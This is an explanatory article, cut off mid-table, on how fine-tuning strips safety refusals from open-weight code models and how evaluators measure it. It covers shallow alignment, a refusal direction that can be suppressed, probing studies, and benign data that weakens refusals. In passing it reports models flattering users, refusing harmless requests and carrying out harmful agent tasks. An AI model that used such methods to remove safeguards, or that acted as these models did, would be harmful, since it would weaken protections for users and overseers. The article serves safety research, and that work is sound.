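# Fine-tuning that removes safeguards or adds harmful capability in open-weight code models, and how evaluators test for it

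## Open-weight code models and what fine-tuning changes in them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further (fine-tuning). Companies fine-tune models to adapt them to their own software, and researchers do it to study how models work. Fine-tuning can also weaken the developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, and make a model better at tasks such as breaking into computer systems. Developers, government institutes and academic groups therefore try to measure what a released model could do after others fine-tune it.

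"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most models called open source come without the data or code that produced them. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM family of open-weight models.) The weights are enough for fine-tuning. A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall weights that are already public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes.

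A code model is a language model specialised for programming, or a general-purpose one that programmers widely use for it. Many now work as agents that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and tests, and react to the results.

### How a code model learns to refuse

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and code and adjusts its weights to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both.

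Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training stages of one code model in some detail. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, started from a general pre-trained model with 80 billion parameters and continued training it on trillions of further tokens, mostly natural data such as source code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion of the tokens came from whole repositories, so that the model could learn how a project's files depend on one another. The team then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example requests paired with the answers it should give. The examples included records of agents completing tasks, answers to questions about documentation, and in-house data chosen partly for "safety behaviors". Finally, the team trained several specialist versions, including one for web development, and merged their abilities into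 a single model.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The simplest method is to include such requests among the supervised fine-tuning examples, with a polite refusal as the correct answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more elaborate method for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models the company released in August 2025. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. It also filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

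Filtering the training data is meant to keep knowledge out of the model. Training the model to refuse requests changes how it responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so further training can undo the refusals without removing that knowledge.

### What protection survives a download

Both measures are model-level safeguards, meaning they are built into the weights. A hosted model, which people reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, also has system-level safeguards. Classifiers screen requests and answers, staff watch for patterns of abuse, and the company can close accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a developer can still do while the weights stay private: update the filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down.

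A developer cannot roll back a copy of a model on somebody else's computer or force its operator to use a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and OpenAI says in its model card that some businesses will need to add their own. These filters work only if the operator chooses to use them.

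Safety training and the filtering of pre-training data both continue to affect a model after its weights are released. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available, though a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use one that it finds in a document or through a search tool. Filtering is hard to apply to code models, so for them Tse and colleagues are close to right in concluding that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". Safety training is fragile, however. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so methods for resisting it can only make this harder.

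### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

SFT minimises a quantity that measures how unlikely the model finds the answers it is supposed to give. For a request x and a target answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target, given the request and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training shifts the weights a little at a time so that the probabilities rise. Once all three have reached 0.9, the loss is down to 0.32.

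The formula has no term for safety or anything else outside the examples. Training makes the target responses more likely by the same mechanism whether they are refusals or compliant answers to the same requests. Anything the examples leave out survives only to the extent that the weight changes happen not to disturb it.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, which has since become standard. Their hypothesis was that the change a model needs for a new task is simple in a precise sense: a matrix of low rank, the product of two thin matrices, can represent it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) therefore freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two small ones, B and A:

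W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The trainer picks a small rank r, and the constant α scales the update. B starts as all zeros, so when training begins, the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a plausible size for one layer of a language model, holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the file that stored the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The trainer can share that file by itself, or add BA to the original weights W₀ to get a model of the same size and speed as the original.

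In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Programming suits RL because a computer can often grade an attempt by running the code. Qwen Team took bug fixes from GitHub, restored the broken version of each project, and built checks that had to distinguish the broken version from the repaired one when run. A parallel effort deliberately introduced bugs and produced about 800,000 tasks. Because RL needs no target answers, it can make a model better than any examples its trainers have. But the grader has to be sound. The agents that built Qwen Team's test environments sometimes took superficial shortcuts, and the team had to filter out checks that did not work. RL also takes more work than SFT. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, lists among RL's requirements isolated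 environments for running code, training spread over many machines, and software to coordinate the attempts. Ai2 trained its own 32-billion-parameter coding agent using only SFT and about $2,000 of computing.

### Lost refusals, changed behaviour, added skill

Discussions of "unsafe fine-tuning" often run together three outcomes that call for different tests.

Fine-tuning can make a model fulfil requests it used to refuse. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils according to a stated grader. How much the loss of refusals matters depends on what the model can do without them. The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate this gap before they begin training, and cite evidence that it grows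 with model size.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A test made up only of harmful requests can miss this, because the misbehaviour may appear in answers to harmless questions.

Fine-tuning can also add skill. To test for this, evaluators can check whether the model now solves security problems that it could not solve before. Practical exercises with a definite solution are well suited to this. One example is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system.

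Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals and its capability independently. Removing a weak model's refusals makes it compliant but no more capable. A model that already helps with almost any security request has few refusals to lose, but it may still gain skill. A high attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more dangerous in practice, and a low rate does not prove that its abilities are unchanged.

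All three can happen with or without harmful intent. Many teams have ordinary reasons to fine-tune. The *SERA* developers argue that the main advantage of an open-weight coding model is that a company can specialise it to private code, whose conventions no outside model has seen. Such a team may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, which Tse and colleagues class as an accident, separate from misuse. Their deliberate cases range from ordinary users, who do not alter weights, to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Most people lack the hardware to fine-tune the largest models, but this gives limited protection because one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

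Where the training happens also matters. Some providers offer a fine-tuning service, in which a customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of its model, and the customer uses that version through the provider's interface. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect the examples, test the resulting model, run classifiers alongside it and close the account. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through such a service can still override a model's refusals, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used one. Experiments on a hosted service can therefore show what training does to a model, but when someone trains a downloaded copy, no one is in a position to notice or intervene.

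### Why code is a hard domain

A program's maintainer and an attacker may use exactly the same words to request a search for a memory error in the program and an input that triggers it. The maintainer wants the input to prove that the bug is real and, later, that the repair works, while the attacker wants it as the first step of a break-in. The requests differ in who is asking and whether they have permission to access the system, but the text might not reveal either.

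Trained refusal handles such cases poorly. A strict model refuses requests from legitimate security staff, which evaluators count as over-refusal, and a lenient one helps intruders. A hosted provider can avoid some of these errors by checking who its customers are, but a publisher of open weights cannot.

Filtering the training data is no easy substitute. A developer can remove much of the literature on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general model, but a programming model has to understand how software fails because much of its job is fixing those failures. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. The purpose of a fine-tuning run can be just as hard to tell from its data. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has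 released open-weight models, called Antares, that search for vulnerabilities in code. This is defensive work, but attackers also want this skill.

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The same article reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example of a ransomware crew that can change tactics in a week when a hospital cannot. Much of this disagreement depends on how long defenders have with a new capability before it becomes freely available.

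### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in security work (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

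The lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. The upper one comes from simulated corporate networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack on its own. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests and the networks have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in security skill that AISI has recorded. AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

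The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the newest closed models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to seven months, and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's security index, against 171 for the two leading closed models, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

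Open models are somewhat closer to closed ones in general ability, including coding. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on December 3 that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that a public closed model first achieved 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform, though. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic work from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open models struggled even with those.

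A lag in months is also only a relative measure, and a model six months behind a fast-moving frontier can still be highly skilled. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. Real attackers seemed to get less out of these models than testers did, at least in mid-2026. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that June, in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in circulation was not very good, and that attackers' skill in using the models at scale had not caught up with their desire to do so.

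## How a few hundred examples can undo refusals

Fine-tuning on 300 examples can remove nearly all of a code model's refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on three collections of requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate rose from 52% to 95%. Ordinary programming ability changed much less, with the share of short coding problems solved on the first try falling from 42% to 38%.

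Some models differed from the averages. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B complied with 8% of the requests in one collection, so fine-tuning had many refusals to remove, but Llama-3.2-3B already complied with 82% of those in another. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's coding score rose from 60% to 66% after fine-tuning, while Mistral-7B, already weak at coding, ended up solving almost nothing. The grader, a language model, scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 or higher as a success, which includes answers that engage with a request without doing clearly severe harm. The 95% therefore measures compliance, and the share of answers containing working malware could be much lower.

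### The first words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An answer that opens with "I cannot" will therefore most likely continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" will most likely go on to give the user what they asked for.

Safety-trained models rely heavily on opening their answers with a refusal phrase. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The paper calls this "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training has changed the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output.

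Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time. The log-odds of a refusal are

ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

If fine-tuning brings the probability down to 0.05, they become

ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.9

Log-odds are a natural scale because a model first computes a raw score for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. With only two options, the log-odds are the difference between their scores. Here that difference has moved by about 5.1, a large change in the odds (a factor of 171), but only at one point in the answer. Even if everything after that point stays the same, the model goes from refusing nine times in ten to refusing one time in twenty. These numbers are close to those of Tian and colleagues, who estimated that harmful fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05. Across their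 five models, the probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

Safety training can suppress a harmful answer without removing the knowledge behind it. The probability that a model gives the answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first probability. If the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.8, the model almost never gives the answer, but it would still complete it 80% of the time after producing the first token. Fine-tuning only has to make the first token likely again, because the model learned the rest in pre-training.

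Fine-tuning also pushes hardest on the first few tokens of an answer. The loss used in supervised fine-tuning pushes up the target token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.90 for a compliant opening token with a probability of 0.10, but only 0.10 for a token in the middle of the answer that already has a probability of 0.90. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the resulting weight changes were largest for the first few tokens, and the probabilities there moved furthest from the original model's. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

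The researchers also tested this explanation by repeating the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The attack success rate after training was 4.6% instead of 88.9% for Llama-2, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% for Gemma. This is better evidence than the measurements of where the probabilities moved, because restricting the supposed cause largely removed the effect. The penalty is limited as a protection because anyone who trains a downloaded copy can leave it out.

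### Why safety training stops so early

Safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, even though its examples contain whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long. Qi and colleagues traced this to a shortcut that pre-training leaves open. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can already finish a refusal, so it has little left to learn from safety training beyond how to start one. The researchers tested the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had received no safety training, by supplying the first words of a refusal for them to continue. Depending on the wording, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma.

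The usual training methods also don't penalise the shortcut. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores only for answers it produces, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a mathematical argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from the premise that a model tends to continue in the direction the text has already taken. If the base model gives each later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal from those tokens shrinks towards zero as ε does, and training changes little besides the opening. The theorem assumes near-certainty, which real models don't have. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B,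 Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which they regard as high for open-ended prose. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which the model learns less from later tokens but still learns something.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different reason for the same concentration. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. Both mechanisms could operate together, but neither makes shallow safety inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the pattern as established in current models, but describes a defensive model trained to assess a conversation before it answers. In that model, the changes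 from safety training extend across the whole assessment and peak near the decision.

Safety training also uses orders of magnitude less data than pre-training, which gives a code model most of its skill. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises a theory that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a model under further training rebounds towards the behaviour it learned from its largest dataset. Refusals also seem to occupy less of the network than capabilities do. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites a finding that deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour, while deleting a similar share elsewhere leaves its capabilities intact. The rebound theory gives a plausible reason for the direction in which a model drifts, but it's hard to see how it alone could account for a collapse within six updates.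 The concentration on opening tokens explains that speed better.

### A single direction for refusal

Qi and colleagues located refusal in the model's output, while Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in the network's internal activity. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and the model's activity can contain more or less of that pattern.

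Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction per model that controlled refusal. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful instructions, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, a Gemma model with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because suppressing the direction reduces refusals and adding it increases them, the direction helps to cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

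Describing refusal as "a single direction" now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and for vague requests, and found geometrically distinct directions for them. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a core that the directions share, with category-specific parts that shape the style of the refusal. That shared core matters more than the exact number of directions for explaining how refusals are lost.

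The refusal direction also moves during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three models during ordinary instruction training and found that it drifted in all of them, most sharply early on. The paper presents this drift only as a possible cause of weakened safety.

Both accounts trace refusal to something small, either a few token positions or a pattern of internal activity, and they fit together because the pattern could work by raising the scores of a refusal's opening words. Tian and colleagues found a link of this kind in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Pushing the model's internal activity away from refusal made refusal openings less likely and raised the attack success rate on 30 requests from about 10% to 63%.

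### What the model can still tell apart

A model might stop refusing because training has erased the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, or because that difference remains but no longer leads to a refusal. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with probes. A probe is usually a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal activity, without changing the model itself (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

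They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, each before and after training on 300 general harmful examples. For each version, they recorded the activity in every layer at the last token of the prompt, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. They then trained simple probes to tell the two groups apart, testing each probe on the fifth of the requests held out from its training. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

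In the later layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 in all three models after fine-tuning, and the curves for the original and fine-tuned versions nearly coincided. Still, the fine-tuned models complied with almost all of a collection of 198 harmful cybersecurity requests. Their attack success rates were 98.48%, 96.97% and 97.47%, up from 8%, 25% and 31% before fine-tuning.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show whether the original safety mechanism is still there with only its last connection cut. They trained a new probe for each version of each model, and a new probe will find whatever pattern separates the requests now, even if the original model used a different pattern to trigger refusals.

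Another of their measurements suggests that the pattern did change. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 54.4° on average during fine-tuning, and by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. At 90° the old and new directions would have nothing in common. At 54.4°, a part of the network still tuned to the old direction would pick up only about 58% of a signal along the new one, since the cosine of 54.4° is 0.58.

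Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons that had responded to harmful requests in the original models, and reported that 44% to 55% of these neurons became less active after fine-tuning. They interpreted this as widespread suppression. But if activity rose or fell at random, about half of the neurons would become less active, so the percentages alone are weak evidence of suppression.

A more basic worry is that probes may detect wording instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and got accuracies above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests. On unfamiliar collections, accuracy often fell sharply. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on familiar data but recognised only 7.5% of the requests in a new harmful collection. A classifier that only counted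 words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged at least three quarters of the rewritten requests. Probes also wrongly flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

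Tian and colleagues tested their probes on requests from the same collection they had used for training. Wang and colleagues found that high scores are least informative in this setting. Some of the 0.97 score could come from differences in phrasing, which any model must register to read a request. The result shows that the fine-tuned models could still distinguish the two groups of requests, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they still represent harm itself.

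Better evidence for that comes from changing the internal signal and observing the effect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' internal activity. The researchers gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though that push makes models refuse. So a model can refuse a request it internally classifies as harmless, and can comply with one it classifies as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that its own harmfulness and refusal directions carried over to the five model families it tested.

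*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that training models to accept harmful instructions barely affected how they classified those instructions internally. This supports the general idea behind Tian and colleagues' probe result but seems hard to reconcile with a rotation of 54°. The two findings may be compatible, since a boundary can tilt and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the studies used different measures.

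Another result from Tian and colleagues makes it hard to believe that fine-tuning simply turns refusal off. They gave the five fine-tuned models harmless prompts that sound harmful, like the Python-process example. The models refused 4% of these on average before fine-tuning and 59% afterwards, even though they now complied with nearly every request for malicious code. They could still refuse, but their refusals no longer matched the requests that used to trigger them. Neither a weaker refusal direction nor a less likely refusal opening predicts this increase.

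### General harmful data did more damage than malicious code

If refusal has a shared core, training that weakens it in one domain should weaken it in others. Tian and colleagues tested this by training three copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the same procedure, each on a different set of 300 harmful examples. Two sets covered malicious code and cybersecurity, and the third contained general harmful requests. They then measured how often each copy complied with requests for malicious code.

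All three sets weakened the model's safeguards, and the general set weakened them most on every test. Fine-tuning on it raised the attack success rate from 8.08% to 98.48% on the first collection, from 25.84% to 97.19% on the second, and from 30.70% to 91.63% on the third.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain why general data can do harm in the code domain. A summary of that research on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, notes that harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. It suggests that fine-tuning often acts on the shared refusal signal, in which case examples from any category could weaken refusal in all of them. This doesn't explain why general data did *more* harm than code data.

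The experiment is too small to show that general datasets usually do more damage than malicious code. It compares three datasets on one model, and datasets also differ in the length and style of their answers and in how fully those answers comply. With other datasets, the malicious code might well do more damage. The safer conclusion is that the topic of the training data is a poor guide to which refusals a model will keep. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can't protect a code model just by searching customers' uploads for malware, and someone assessing a modified model should test how it handles malicious code even if the training examples contained none.

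### Answers that begin as refusals and then comply

Tian and colleagues tested whether the first few words of an answer determine its safety, in which case a model that still opened with a refusal would still be safe. They used a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that they had trained on one of the code-specific harmful sets. They grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model's answer would open with a refusal, then checked how the answers ended.

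| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Began as a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76.5%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (68.8%) |

Of the 110 answers, 83 (about three quarters) began as refusals but then gave harmful content. A higher initial probability may have helped a little, but the groups are too small to be sure. The 95% confidence intervals for the two larger groups are roughly 65% to 85% and 51% to 82%.

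This goes beyond the shallow-alignment account. Qi and colleagues found that base models with no safety training gave harmful answers at most 16% of the time once their answers began with a refusal. Tian and colleagues' model did so far more often, even when it was almost certain to open with a refusal. The models and test requests differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide suggests that fine-tuning changed what the model writes after a refusal as well as how it begins. Lyu and colleagues had already found that a model can be diverted into a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal, and argued that protecting the opening isn't enough. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) makes the related point that a single training response can contain both safe and unsafe parts.

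Qwen2.5-Coder-7B seems to have failed in two different ways. After training on general harmful data, its probability of opening with a refusal was 0.05, so its refusals mostly vanished at the first word, as the shallow account predicts. After training on code-specific data, that probability was still at least 0.3 for all 110 requests and at least 0.6 for 100 of them, so the failure seems to have come later in the response. Tian and colleagues used different requests for the two measurements, and this part of the study covers only one model and one training set, so it is unclear how common the late failure is.

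A quick way to count refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this method would count many of the 83 answers as safe. Arditi and colleagues also matched phrases, but they added a second model to judge whether the content was harmful, because a refusal phrase doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is harmful. Tian and colleagues had their grader score the text after the refusal. For the same reason, their proposed defence trains a model on complete refusals as well as on their opening words.

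## Refusals weakened by harmless training data

A company that fine-tunes a coding model on its own bug fixes and code reviews can weaken the model's refusals, even though nothing in those examples is harmful.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed early on that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers sorted training data into three levels of risk. Explicitly harmful data pairs harmful requests with compliant answers. Implicitly harmful data contains nothing a content filter would flag but is designed to make the model put obedience first. Benign data is ordinary material used to make a model more useful.

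They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat themselves and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, then gave both models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5 before and after training. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
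|---|---|---|
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ordinary datasets held thousands of examples but caused only 14% to 29% of the increase that 100 harmful examples did. Ordinary training consistently weakened both models' refusals more in four categories than in the others. One of the four was malware, which is a concern for anyone building a coding tool.

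### Why harmless examples might weaken refusals

One explanation is that helpful examples teach a model to comply. Every request in an ordinary dataset gets an answer, so training makes openings that answer more likely and never reinforces refusals. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, saw signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, the model began every refusal of a harmful web-browsing task with "I cannot". After training on records of harmless browsing, it gave high probabilities to openings that started carrying out the harmful task.

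But compliant answers can't be the whole cause. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained the model on its own answers. The questions were harmless, so these answers presumably complied about as often as the datasets' original answers, but training on them did far less damage to safety. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before.

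The researchers concluded that new content drives the loss, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. There is a catch, though, because a model's own answers give training very little to change. Suppose a model chooses between two openings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the training targets are random draws from those same probabilities. Nine times in ten the target is the likelier opening, which pushes its score up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten the target is the other opening, which pushes the likelier one's score down by 0.9. On average the pushes cancel:

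0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So the experiment can't separate the effect of new content from the effect of simply moving the weights further.

Qi and colleagues suggested another cause, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Fraser and colleagues' result fits this, but if forgetting is the cause, it is very selective. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 harmless samples brought a Llama 3 model's attack success rate to 75.4%. Two safety-trained versions that had refused every harmful test request beforehand ended at 85.7% and 59.6%. Two other abilities the models had acquired, including answering science questions, declined much less. Forgetting alone doesn't explain that difference, so the explanation also needs a reason why refusals are especially fragile, such as their dependence on the first few words of an answer.

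He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied the overlap between harmless and harmful training examples. If a harmless example shifts a model's weights in a similar direction to a harmful one, training on it also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 13%. Training it on 100 harmless examples that overlapped strongly with harmful ones raised the rate to 71%, compared with 66% after training on 100 explicitly harmful examples.

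Many of the overlapping examples were lists or maths problems. Random samples of these also did more damage than random general instructions, with attack success rates of 39% for lists and 56% for maths. A random 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, produced a rate of 41%. This may be partly because the answers open with a numbered step or a calculation, which makes the model less likely to begin its response with a refusal.

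Of these explanations, only overlap predicts which harmless data should do the most harm, and the jump from 13% to 71% is strong evidence for it. But the measured similarities are tiny. On a scale from −1 to 1, He and colleagues found an average similarity to harmful examples of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random instructions. Lists and GSM8K also did similar damage despite their different scores. Average overlap therefore looks like a rough indicator of a dataset's risk, and some of the damage probably has other causes.

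### Models trained on ordinary code

Hahm and colleagues ran the most direct test on code. They fine-tuned five models on harmless records of agents solving problems by writing and running code. They then tested the models in a sandbox on 2,085 risky tasks, such as deleting the file that stores a computer's user accounts. Attack success here means the agent carried out the harmful task.

| Model | Attack success | Refusals |
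|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
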